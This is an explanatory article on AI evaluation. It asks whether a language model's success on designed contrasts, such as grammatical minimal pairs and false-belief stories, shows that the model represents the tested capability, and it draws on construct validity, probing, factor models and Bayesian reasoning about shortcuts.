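# Whether a model's success on a designed contrast shows that it represents the tested capability

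## What are a designed contrast, a capability and a representation?

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers use such models to answer questions, write code and carry out other tasks. To find out what a model can do, researchers often test it on a designed contrast, which is a set of test items in matched conditions that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature under test. When the model gives the right answer in every condition, researchers commonly take this as evidence of a capability, and sometimes as evidence about what happens inside the model.

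Here is one such item: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red. What colour does Anna think the cup is?" The right answer is blue. If only the question changes, to "What colour is the cup?", the right answer becomes red. The two items make a designed contrast because the story is the same in both. A program that picks one of the two colours by a fixed rule that ignores the question, such as repeating the last colour in the story, will give the same answer to both items. It scores 50% if the evaluator counts items one by one, but 0% if she gives credit only when both answers in a pair are right. A program that tosses a coin between the two colours scores 25% on average when both answers must be right.

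The cup story is a simplified false-belief test, which psychologists give to children. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses a version in which someone moves a boy's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while the boy, Maxi, is away. Anyone who says that Maxi will look in the green cupboard has reported where the chocolate is instead of where Maxi thinks it is.

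### Minimal pairs and how to score them

The simplest designed contrast is a minimal pair, two items that differ in one small respect. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, built a test of English grammar out of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each. One pair consists of "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, which one can obtain by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it:

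P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The model succeeds on a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Its score is the share of pairs on which it succeeds, and guessing yields 50%.

With this rule the evaluator need not ask the model about grammar or train it on labelled examples, so the test cannot teach the distinction. But a sentence's probability depends on more than grammar, since longer sentences and rarer words also lower it. Warstadt and colleagues therefore matched the two sentences in length and let them differ in at most one vocabulary item. Their templates sometimes produced odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but the oddness affects both sentences in a pair equally, so it does not change which one gets the higher probability.

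GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 81.5%, the best of the four models that Warstadt and colleagues tested. Individual human judges scored 88.6%. The simplest model, which predicts each word from only the four before it, scored 61.2% overall and 79.5% on irregular verb forms ("Aaron broke the unicycle" against "Aaron broken the unicycle"). Counts of short word sequences can therefore be enough to pick the acceptable sentence in many carefully matched pairs. The scoring rule also gives a model that assigns the acceptable sentence a 1% higher probability the same credit as one that assigns it a probability a thousand times higher. Warstadt and colleagues describe the result as "indirect evidence" about linguistic knowledge, which seems right.

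To apply the same rule to the cup, an evaluator can give the model the story followed by "Anna thinks the cup is" and compare the probabilities of "blue" and "red" as the next word.

### Four claims in one question

The question of whether success on a contrast shows that the model represents the tested capability combines four separate claims. For the cup example, they are as follows.

1. The model tells these items apart: it answers "blue" and "red" in the right places on the items that the evaluator gave it.
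2. The model has the capability over a wider range: it would keep belief and fact apart for other people, objects and wordings.
3. The model's activations carry the variable that the test manipulates, such as the colour that Anna believes the cup to be.
4. The model uses that variable to produce its answer.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. To find out what information they carry, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the probe g maps f_l(x), the activations at layer l for input x, to an estimate of the property z. Researchers also intervene on activations, changing them while the model runs and observing the output, to find out which information the model uses. One common form is the interchange intervention, which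 sets part of the activations to the values they would take on a different input (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*).

A model may tell the items apart without any wider capability, because it met the same items in training or because it follows a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers without using the feature under test. In the cup example, one shortcut is "If the question contains *think*, give the first colour." A model's activations may also carry highly relevant information in an easily readable form that the model does not use, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*. However, a model cannot use a variable that its activations do not carry.

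van Duijn and colleagues sort evidence in a similar way, into behavioural (what the model answers), representational (what its activations encode) and mechanistic (what it causally uses). For theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe and want, they rate the behavioural evidence on language models as extensive and the other two kinds as sparse. Most of what anyone knows about models and false beliefs therefore consists of answers.

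The phrase "represents the capability" must also be made more precise before anyone can test it. A model may have a capability, but what it represents, if it represents anything, is variables. A state that represented "the ability to track beliefs" would carry information about the model's own abilities, which is a different subject. In the cup story, three variables matter: the colour Anna believes the cup is, the colour it really is, and which of the two the question concerns. A model with the capability gives the believed colour when asked about Anna's belief and the real colour when asked about the cup. The testable question is whether success on the contrast shows that the model carries the believed and real colours as separate variables and uses the one it is asked about.

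The opening pair changes only what the question is about and leaves both the real and the believed colour the same. To get evidence about the believed colour, an evaluator has to vary it. She can write "Anna believes the cup is green", leave the real cup red, and check that the answer about Anna changes while the answer about the cup stays the same.

### What it is to have a capability

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with a conditional: a person can do something if she would do it, were she to try. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) extend this analysis to models, proposing that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The reliability requirement excludes luck, since a program that outputs random words will eventually answer "blue" to the question about Anna.

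Trying is the harder notion, because it seems to presuppose a mind. Harding and Sharadin instead count a model as trying to do a thing when its output is best explained as directed at that thing. They also propose checking its behaviour. The output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when she changes something irrelevant. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly outputs 57. But it will still output 57 if the user replaces 23 with 24, so it was following the instruction rather than adding. In the cup story, the answer about Anna should change with the colour in the first sentence, and stay the same if she is renamed Omar.

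This check is itself a designed contrast, which partly explains the appeal of contrasts as evidence of capability. The full definition also requires some set of background conditions, such as a prompt format and a way of sampling answers, in which the model succeeds reliably across all the queries on which it tries. Harding and Sharadin have the evaluator discard outputs that fail the check for trying and count successes among the rest. If the model tries on only a narrow range of queries, the evaluator should be wary of claiming that it has the ability. They also concede that no behavioural check can distinguish two procedures whose outputs agree under all conditions, and that finding out what a model was doing may require looking inside it.

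*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour, without reference to trying. A model has the capability when its average score over a distribution of queries and a distribution of prompts stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of meaning in either. This account can disagree with the conditional one. Suppose a model distinguishes belief from fact under one prompt format but confuses them under ten others. On the conditional account it has the capability, because one suitable set of conditions is enough. Its average may still fall short of the baseline. *The Master Key Hypothesis* would then call the capability latent, meaning that prompting or steering (pushing the activations in a chosen direction) can bring it out without further training. The conditional account seems the better fit when the concern is what somebody could get a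 model to do, while the average says more about what an ordinary user will see.

On either account, a capability claim is incomplete until it states its conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical list of these, drawing on Harding and Sharadin. Where possible, the evaluator should identify the system's version, architecture and any extra training. She should also record the access method, the settings, the tools and the limit on queries or tokens (the word-pieces a model reads and writes).

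The conditions matter so much because performance can differ from competence. Cognitive scientists take this distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky, using "competence" for an underlying capacity and "performance" for how it shows itself on a particular occasion, under particular constraints. A child may fail a false-belief test because she does not understand the wording of the question, as van Duijn and colleagues note. A model may fail one because it cannot produce the required answer format, even though it assigns the right completion the higher probability. Scoring by probabilities, as in a minimal pair, removes the format obstacle. Failure is therefore weak evidence against a capability until the evaluator has dealt with such obstacles, and she must likewise deal with shortcuts before success is more than weak evidence for one. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for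 how far a score supports a claim about an unobserved attribute.

### What it is to represent something

Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, acknowledge that there may be no concept of representation they can all accept. Still, three conditions recur in discussions of representation: a state carries information about a variable, the system uses the state as information about that variable, and the state can be wrong about it.

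Information is the weakest of these. A state R carries information about a variable z when knowing R reduces uncertainty about z. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information, which one can write as

I(z, R) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H(z) is the entropy of z, the average surprise in learning its value, and H(z | R) is the entropy that remains once R is known. Suppose Anna believes in a blue cup in half of the test stories and in a red cup in the other half. H(z) is then one bit. If some pattern of activations differs without exception between the two sets of stories, nothing remains uncertain and the pattern carries the full bit. If the pattern is unrelated to her belief, it carries zero. Yetman's condition requires only more than zero, and a language model clears that with ease, because the word "blue" stands in the prompt and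 almost any activations that register the prompt will carry some trace of it. By the same standard, in an example from Baker and colleagues, a person's heart rate represents her level of excitement.

Philosophers usually add that the system must use the information. Yetman requires that the system be able to exploit the information, that doing so enable robust behaviour concerning the feature, and that the state play a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Someone who finds her way around Toronto with a map exploits the information it carries about the streets, whereas someone who soaks up spilled milk with it uses only the paper. So the state must affect behaviour in a way that fits its content. Suppose a researcher changes the supposed state for Anna's belief from blue to green. If the model now answers "green" about Anna and still answers "red" about the cup, the effect fits.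 If the model starts to produce gibberish, the researcher has broken something and learned little about the state's content. Geiger and colleagues describe a widely shared view that content depends on what brings a state about as well as on its effects.

Information alone does not explain how a representation can be wrong. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if every state that represented something had to carry that information, misrepresentation would be impossible. Baker and colleagues illustrate a related problem for statistical information with a person who puts on prismatic glasses that flip the image. She will reach to the left for an object on her right. Yet her visual states depend on the positions of objects as strictly as anyone's, so they carry as much information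 as before, and measuring that information gives no reason to say that they misrepresent where anything is.

The cup story allows two errors that are easy to confuse. The first is Anna's false belief that the cup is blue when it is red. A model that reads the story correctly will register that her belief is false. The second would be the model's own error, an internal state that marks Anna as believing the cup is red. If the model has such a state and then answers "red" when asked about Anna's belief, the wrong state explains the wrong answer.

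The fields differ over how much of this to require. Computer scientists often call any activity in a network's hidden layers a representation of the input. Neuroscientists frequently add that the information must be in a usable format, which they test by checking whether a linear decoder can read it. Signals from the retina, for instance, contain an object's identity, but the brain has to process them further before such a decoder can extract it. Many philosophers require that the system actually use the information. Baker and colleagues don't rank these positions because they serve different research projects, which is sensible for many purposes. But the question about the cup calls for the strictest sense. If carrying information were enough, almost any model that registers the prompt would represent Anna's belief, and a test would be pointless.

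Philosophers also disagree. Yetman's conditions include no separate clause on error, and Yetman offers them as jointly sufficient without insisting that each is necessary. Nicholas Shea, whose work on representation Yetman draws on, holds that correct representation explains successful behaviour and incorrect representation explains failure. Yetman finds this too strong, because a traveller who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map. In the cup example, a model that carried Anna's belief accurately but always answered with the other colour would get every question about her belief wrong, yet on Yetman's account it could still represent what she believes.

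## What makes a test a valid measure of a capability?

Suppose an evaluator writes 200 pairs of items like the ones about Anna's cup, and a model gets both answers right in 190 of them, a score of 95%. The evaluator wants to report that the model can distinguish what a character believes from what is true. Whether the score supports that report is a question of construct validity. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what the term requires. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three influential accounts and asks which suits language models.

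### Networks, inferences and causes

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observable things. They called this web of relations a nomological (law-related) network. On this account, no single test defines belief-tracking. A researcher first writes down what should and should not correlate with it, then checks whether test scores follow that pattern. Correlations with tests of the same or related constructs are convergent evidence, while weak or absent correlations with tests of constructs that are distinct in the network are discriminant evidence.

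For the belief contrast, the evaluator might expect models with high scores to also do well on false-belief stories written by someone else and at predicting whom a lie will fool. She might expect scores on the contrast to have little relation to skill at multiplication. She needs to test many models to check these correlations, because one model's score of 95% can't show a correlation. She also has to show that her items cover the task and were not in the model's training data.

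Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, located validity in the inference from a score to a claim or a use. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write such an inference as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion. The evaluator states the conclusion she wants, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

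If the items are independent of the model and she sampled enough of them independently from one distribution, she can conclude from the 95% that the model would do about as well on new pairs from the same source. This conclusion requires no assumptions about belief. To conclude that the model will keep a witness's beliefs apart from the facts when it summarises a police interview, she needs evidence that scores on cup stories predict errors in such summaries.

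Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 for two stricter conditions: the attribute must exist, and variation in it must cause variation in the scores. In the cup example, models must differ in some attribute of belief-tracking, and those differences must cause the differences in their scores. Correlations with other tests cannot establish this. The evaluator would have to find whatever inside the model distinguishes the believed colour from the real one, change it, and see whether the score changes (a later section describes the methods). Such a finding in one model would not show whether the same cause explains why another model scores 70%.

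Only Borsboom's account makes internal causes part of validity itself. On the other two, evidence about internal causes can strengthen the case for a test, but a test can be valid without that evidence.

### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben favours Cronbach and Meehl's account over Messick and Kane's. He objects that the latter offers little help in saying what the construct is, and that it mixes the meaning of a score with the ethics of its use. He notes that even Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them.

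Freiesleben argues, against Borsboom, that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess theory of mind as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble it. He finds the results of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs, too fragmentary so far to answer this objection. Researchers have identified mechanisms for narrow matters such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. Supporting realism about a capability like reasoning would require robust mappings between internal structures and the whole pattern of behaviour associated with that capability.

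Networks also suit language models because an evaluator can easily run another benchmark on the same models, whereas psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs. Freiesleben recommends drawing up the network before writing any test, and starting from a mature theory of human abilities, such as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. That theory arranges abilities in three layers: narrow tasks, broad capabilities such as reasoning, and one general factor. He concedes that it describes humans and may need revision for models, and that a conflict between scores and the network doesn't by itself show whether the test or the network is at fault. He would usually suspect the test first, since benchmark design is still immature.

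Borsboom objects that correlations, however large, are never enough to show that a test is valid. Freiesleben answers that if there are causal structures, they will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least necessary. Even if there are none, Freiesleben argues, agreement partly justifies using the vocabulary of human psychology. A defender of Borsboom can accept that agreement is necessary in the first case but reply that this is a weak requirement. Two tests may correlate across models merely because larger models do better on both.

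The defender has two further replies. First, Borsboom's account concerns what validity is, whereas the shortage of mechanistic evidence concerns what anyone can currently show. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat Borsboom's and Kane's accounts as complementary, with Borsboom's supplying an ontology and Kane's an epistemology. If that is right, a lack of evidence about mechanisms leaves a test's validity unknown but does not count against Borsboom's account. Second, the belief contrast is much narrower than reasoning. A mechanism that keeps two colours apart and picks the one in question is closer in scale to addition, where interpretability has had some success. Freiesleben's doubts therefore seem well founded for reasoning but less so for the belief contrast.

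Freiesleben also considers a fallback position, that a capability is just the corresponding behaviour. But success on belief stories does not cause success on reasoning problems, so the account would then describe only correlations, not causes. A stricter defender could refuse to speak of measuring capabilities in models at all. He thinks this is too restrictive because people find such language useful for describing and predicting what models do, and that seems a sufficient reason to keep it.

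The choice between accounts matters less than one might expect for the question about representation. The claim that the model uses a state that carries Anna's believed colour is a claim about internal causes under any theory of validity. An evaluator who adopts the network account may therefore call her contrast a valid measure of belief-tracking and still not know whether that claim is true.

### Stating the claim and the theory behind it

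How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on how far her claim goes beyond what she measured. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework on this idea and quotes Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The remark also fits Kane's view, so the two accounts overlap considerably.

In this framework, the evaluator first asks whether her claim concerns a criterion, which she can measure directly, or a construct, which she cannot. Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as an example. If the claim is about accuracy on such questions, the evaluator mainly has to show that the items cover the subject and that the result holds in the settings she cares about. If it is about answering scientific questions in general,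 she must also show that GPQA scores predict that broader ability, for instance by comparing them with results on real graduate exams. If it is about general reasoning, she also needs convergent and discriminant evidence, and evidence that the test reflects the internal structure of reasoning. A score may therefore support the claim about multiple-choice questions even if it cannot support the one about reasoning.

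For the belief contrast, the corresponding claims would be that the model answers cup stories correctly, that it answers questions about characters' beliefs in ordinary fiction, and that it has theory of mind. Supporting the last claim requires a network that relates theory of mind to other constructs and to observable performance. Salaudeen and colleagues say that an explicit network for AI constructs is missing, so an evaluator who makes this claim currently has to supply much of the theory.

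Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, make a related demand. Anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already assumes some theory of what capability is, they argue, and should state it. Averaging over items, which most evaluators do, amounts to assuming classical test theory:

φᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed result on item i, θᵢ is the true score on that item, and εᵢ is an error that averages out to zero. That assumption is reasonable for people who make random slips, but a language model's results shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding conversation. If all 200 cup stories use one phrasing that happens to suit the model, adding more stories with that phrasing will not remove the bias.

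Other theories treat the same answers differently. A cognitive diagnostic model, which comes from educational testing, assumes that a test-taker either has or lacks each skill that an item requires:

P(correct) = 1 − s with the required skills, and g without them

The slip probability s is the chance that someone with the required skills gets an item wrong, and the guess probability g is the chance that someone without them gets it right, by luck or by a shortcut. Suppose s is 0.05 and a model without the skill tosses a coin for each answer, so that g is 0.25 for a pair. Each correct pair then multiplies the odds that the model has the skill by 0.95/0.25, or 3.8. But if a model without the skill can use a shortcut to get 95% of the pairs right, g is also 0.95 and the multiplier is 1, so adding more pairs won't help the evaluator learn whether the model has the skill.

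Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks with varied phrasings and analysed the results under four theories to show that the choice of theory matters in practice. Classical test theory mostly ranked the models in the same order as item response theory, which estimates an underlying ability and allows for how hard each item is. But one model with equal accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task had a lower estimated ability on sarcasm, where the items were easier. The estimates for social reasoning also rose markedly when Jo and Wilson added "world knowledge" to the assumed skills, because low scores on recommending films could then be attributed to weak world knowledge.

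The models' answers stayed the same throughout, and only the assumed structure of skills changed. Jo and Wilson chose that structure themselves for a demonstration, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well these models reason socially. But it shows that an estimate of social reasoning can depend heavily on the structure the evaluator assumes. Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish an "Evaluation Card" stating what a higher score means, what structure they assume in the tasks, and which sources of variation they average over or hold fixed. Where feasible, evaluators should also check whether their conclusions hold under other theories.

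### What benchmark designers report

Current practice falls well short of these standards. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search, screening by a language model and selection by 29 expert reviewers narrowed 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 to 445. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each.

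Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, or about 37% of all the articles. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, but this count is lenient because it includes articles that merely suggested their design better captured what users want. Fewer (35.2%) made a comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which is closer to convergent evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most cases a reader cannot tell whether a difference between two models is larger than chance would produce.

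The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers assessed each article in a random sample of 46, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, an error of several points either way would not change the overall findings much. The review covers work only through 2024, so it may not describe newer benchmarks.

### Inferring capabilities from many scores

Convergent and discriminant evidence requires scores from many models on many tests, and public leaderboards supply them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used results for 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. The usual tool for such data is a latent factor model:

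x = Lf + e

For each language model, x contains the 19 subtask scores, and f contains the model's values on a smaller number of unobserved factors, which researchers interpret as capabilities. The matrix L shows how strongly each factor affects each subtask, and e contains the errors specific to each subtask. If two subtasks measure the same capability, both should have high entries in L for the same factor (convergent evidence). A subtask that measures something else should have a low entry for that factor (discriminant evidence).

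The difficulty is that larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. When Kearns fitted an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained, and it tracked the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A factor of this sort may be little more than a measure of size. In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, size enters explicitly as an influence on the factors:

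f = w log n + u

where n is the number of parameters, w says how much each factor grows with size, and u is whatever size does not explain. Kearns also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve along which accuracy tends to rise with size. The result was three substantial factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. One of them bears mainly on subtasks that involve keeping track of a changing situation, such as following objects as people swap them.

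Rescaling the scores seems to be the main reason the dominant factor broke up, although Kearns credits the explicit treatment of size with exposing that factor as an illusion. A version with the rescaled scores and no information about size yielded almost the same factors as the version that included size, at 41%, 37% and 14%.

Kearns withheld each subtask in turn and estimated the capabilities from the other 18, then fitted a regression to the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld subtask and used it to predict the top 20%. The mean squared error averaged 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for a rival method that extracts capabilities without allowing for errors peculiar to single subtasks, and 3.561 for model size alone. The structured model did better than the rival on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the gap in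 average error came from a single subtask on the timing of events. The results suggest that estimated capabilities predict new scores better than size does, but they give only weak grounds for preferring the structured model to the rival.

Even a factor that predicted perfectly would not be a mechanism. It summarises how scores vary together across thousands of models, and two models could have the same value on it while producing their answers by different internal routes. The factors are not unique either. For any invertible matrix A,

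Lf = (LA)(A⁻¹f)

so one can mix the factors into new ones that fit the scores equally well, and the data alone do not say which set is the real one. Kearns describes the model as purely observational, says that it gives no rigorous basis for claims about causes, and suggests that later work intervene on the circuits linked to capabilities.

If the evaluator added her belief contrast as a twentieth subtask, she would learn which other scores rise and fall with it. If its scores correlated with those for object-tracking but not with those for sarcasm, for example, she would have some reason to think that it measures how well models follow a changing situation.

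## What does success on a contrast rule out?

A model that gets 95% of the belief pairs right may have based its answers on what colour Anna believes the cup is, or it may have used a shortcut. Its success is evidence against a particular shortcut only to the extent that a model using that shortcut would probably have failed.

### Weighing a shortcut against the variable

Bayes's rule makes this precise. Let V be the hypothesis that the model uses the variable, S the hypothesis that it follows one particular shortcut, and E the test result. Then

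P(V | E) / P(S | E) = [P(V) / P(S)] × [P(E | V) / P(E | S)]

The left side is the evaluator's posterior odds, the probability of V divided by the probability of S after she has seen the result. The first factor on the right is her prior odds, the same ratio before the test. The second is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the model uses the variable divided by its probability if the model follows the shortcut.

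Suppose every story gives Anna's belief first and the real colour second. A model can then succeed by giving the first colour when the question contains *think* and the last colour otherwise. The evaluator considers this shortcut four times as probable as use of the variable, so her prior odds for the variable are 1 to 4. If a model of either kind fails on 5% of pairs, both kinds are equally likely to get a pair right. The likelihood ratio for a correct pair is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 4 however many correct pairs she adds.

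Now the evaluator reverses the sentences in some stories, so that the real colour comes first. A model that uses the variable still gets 95% of these pairs right. A model that follows the shortcut gives the real colour for Anna's belief and the believed colour for the cup, so it gets a pair right only through slips, say 5% of the time. One correct reversed pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the variable over the shortcut by 0.95/0.05, or 19, raising them from 1:4 to nearly 5:1. A second raises them to about 90:1, if slips on different pairs are independent.

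These odds compare use of the variable with a single shortcut. Another shortcut gives the right answers whichever sentence comes first: "If the question contains *think*, give the colour from the sentence with *believes*; otherwise give the other colour." To defeat it, the evaluator can write stories that never state the belief, so that the model has to infer it from what Anna saw. Another shortcut may work for those stories too. Balancing the items in this way defeats the shortcuts the designer thought of and any others that fail on the same items.

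Success on a contrast does not rule out shortcuts that would also give the right answers. Suppose that before the test an evaluator assigns a 20% probability to the model using the variable, 70% to it using a shortcut on her list, and 10% to it using an unlisted shortcut that would get every item right. If the results rule out every listed shortcut, the probability that the model uses the variable rises to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.10), or about 67%. More items of the same kind cannot raise it further. The 10% is hard to estimate because it covers shortcuts nobody has described, so careful evaluators may reasonably disagree about it.

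### Shortcuts that survive matching

Researchers have designed tests with shortcuts in mind for years. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published HANS, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A model that relies on words the two sentences share gets half the questions wrong. In 2020 Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, which add slightly altered versions of existing benchmark items, usually with a different right answer.

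Simple rules can pick the right sentence even when pairs are closely matched. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, wrote such rules by hand for BLiMP, the grammar test described earlier, and for Zorro, a similar test with a smaller vocabulary. The rules use only the form and position of words and ignore sentence structure. Choosing the sentence whose third-to-last word is "the" is enough for one set of Zorro pairs, and choosing the sentence that contains "more" or "fewer" is enough for another. The rules averaged 93.97% on Zorro and 84.35% on BLiMP, where GPT-2 had scored 81.5%.

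The comparison with GPT-2 favors the rules, because the researchers wrote a separate rule for each set while able to see its items. They also do not claim that language models follow these rules. In Bayes's rule, their result means that P(E | S) is close to 1 for some very simple shortcuts on many of the sets. The probability that a model has learned one of those shortcuts is separate and belongs in the prior odds.

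Subject–verb agreement in BLiMP shows how a designer can block one shortcut but leave another open. In four of the six sets, the verb is right next to its subject, so a model can choose correctly using counts of adjacent words. In the other two, a second noun comes between them, as in "the friend of the twins sings". A model based on counts of five-word sequences did far worse than chance on these two sets. But the subject is still the first noun in every sentence, so a model that makes the verb agree with the first noun will do well on all six sets.

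### Belief items with two colours and random order

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, designed belief items to defeat two shortcuts: repeating the last colour in the story (recency) and repeating the only colour in the story (copying).

In Steele and colleagues' visibility items, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". Steele and colleagues randomised which painter acts last, independently of which one Carol sees, and reported accuracy separately for the two orders. They call the difference in accuracy the order gap. Each of these items contains two colours, so a model cannot succeed by copying the only colour mentioned, and a random choice between the two is right half the time.

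Different ways of answering should produce different patterns. The first three rows of the table follow from the design. The separate accuracies in the last row are estimates based on the two figures that Steele and colleagues report, assuming that each order made up about half the items.

| How the model answers | Seen painter acts last | Seen painter acts first | Overall | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
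| Uses what Carol saw | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Repeats the last colour | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Picks one of the two at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, as measured | about 1.0 | about 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The same overall score can come from quite different behaviour. Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, had an overall accuracy of 0.87, but its order gap shows that it did much better when the right colour was also the last one. A model that repeated the last colour on somewhat more than a quarter of the items, and used what Carol saw on the others, would produce about these figures. When Steele and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt, the 3B model again reached 0.87, but the order made no difference.

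The other two models of about this size also failed. Pythia-2.8b relied only on recency, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable but did not favour the last colour. Three models with seven billion parameters solved the items in either order. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, much larger commercial models, made no errors, but each was tested on only 60 items.

To test for copying, Steele and colleagues used a harder kind of item, about one character's belief about another's belief. Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The right answer is blue. A 3B model scored 0.94 on a version of the task with only one colour in the story, and 0.28 on the version with two. (This 0.28 is the share of right answers and has nothing to do with the order gap of the same size.)

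The score of 0.94 shows that the model could read the story and answer with a colour from it. It is not evidence that the model tracks beliefs about beliefs, because a model that merely copied would have scored about as well. The score of 0.28 is more informative than one near 0.50 would have been. Guessing between the two colours would give the right answer half the time, so this model favoured the wrong answer. Steele and colleagues attribute that to a tendency to report the real colour.

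A model can pass even balanced items by using a rule that works for only one type of story. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.88 on the two-colour items about beliefs about beliefs. When Steele and colleagues replaced the colours with an object that someone moves while its owner is away, Llama's accuracy fell to between 0.57 and 0.65, with an order gap of 0.6 to 0.7, so it was mostly choosing by position. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.97 on the same items, with a gap of only 0.07. An evaluator using only the colour stories would have passed both models.

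Failure on these items can also have more than one explanation. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, scored 0.09 on the two-colour items about beliefs about beliefs, while the version with that training scored 0.94. But the base version also got almost every item right when the prompt led it through two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. Its low score was therefore at least partly due to the plain prompt.

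Steele and colleagues say that, because of these precautions, "a behavioral split we report is evidence about representation". The split is evidence in that it makes recency and copying less likely explanations, but other rules could still produce it. The visibility template names the painter whom Carol sees directly after "sees" and the one she misses after "but not". A model that gives the colour belonging to the first name after "sees" will answer correctly in either order.

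A further experiment, with GPT-4o mini, rules out two simple explanations. A story first states what a character believes about an object's colour, then adds that someone paints the object another colour, either in her sight or out of it. The model switched to the new colour in 91.2% of cases when she saw the painting and kept the stated colour in 83.8% when she did not. When the story restated her belief after a painting she had seen, the model always returned to the stated colour. Repeating the last colour mentioned cannot explain the cases where she did not see the painting, and always following what she sees cannot explain the cases where her belief was restated. A more elaborate rule about key words might still explain all the results. Steele and colleagues also changed the activations of several open models (a later section covers the results).

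### The dispute over theory-of-mind tests

The best-known argument about shortcuts in this area began when Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 classic false-belief tasks in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them. The second, from January 2022, solved 70%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds.

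In one task, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the completion of "She believes that the bag is full of". In another task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The model gave a 98% probability to "basket" as the place where John thinks the cat is.

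*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed these two stories so that the character should no longer have the false belief, or so that the question was about someone who never had it. GPT-3.5 mostly still gave the answer to the original story.

| Story | Ullman's change | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bag | The bag is transparent | 95% |
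| Bag | Sam cannot read | 98% |
| Bag | A friend, whom Sam believes, has told her what is inside | 97% |
| Bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Cat | Mark has told John by phone that he will move the cat | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

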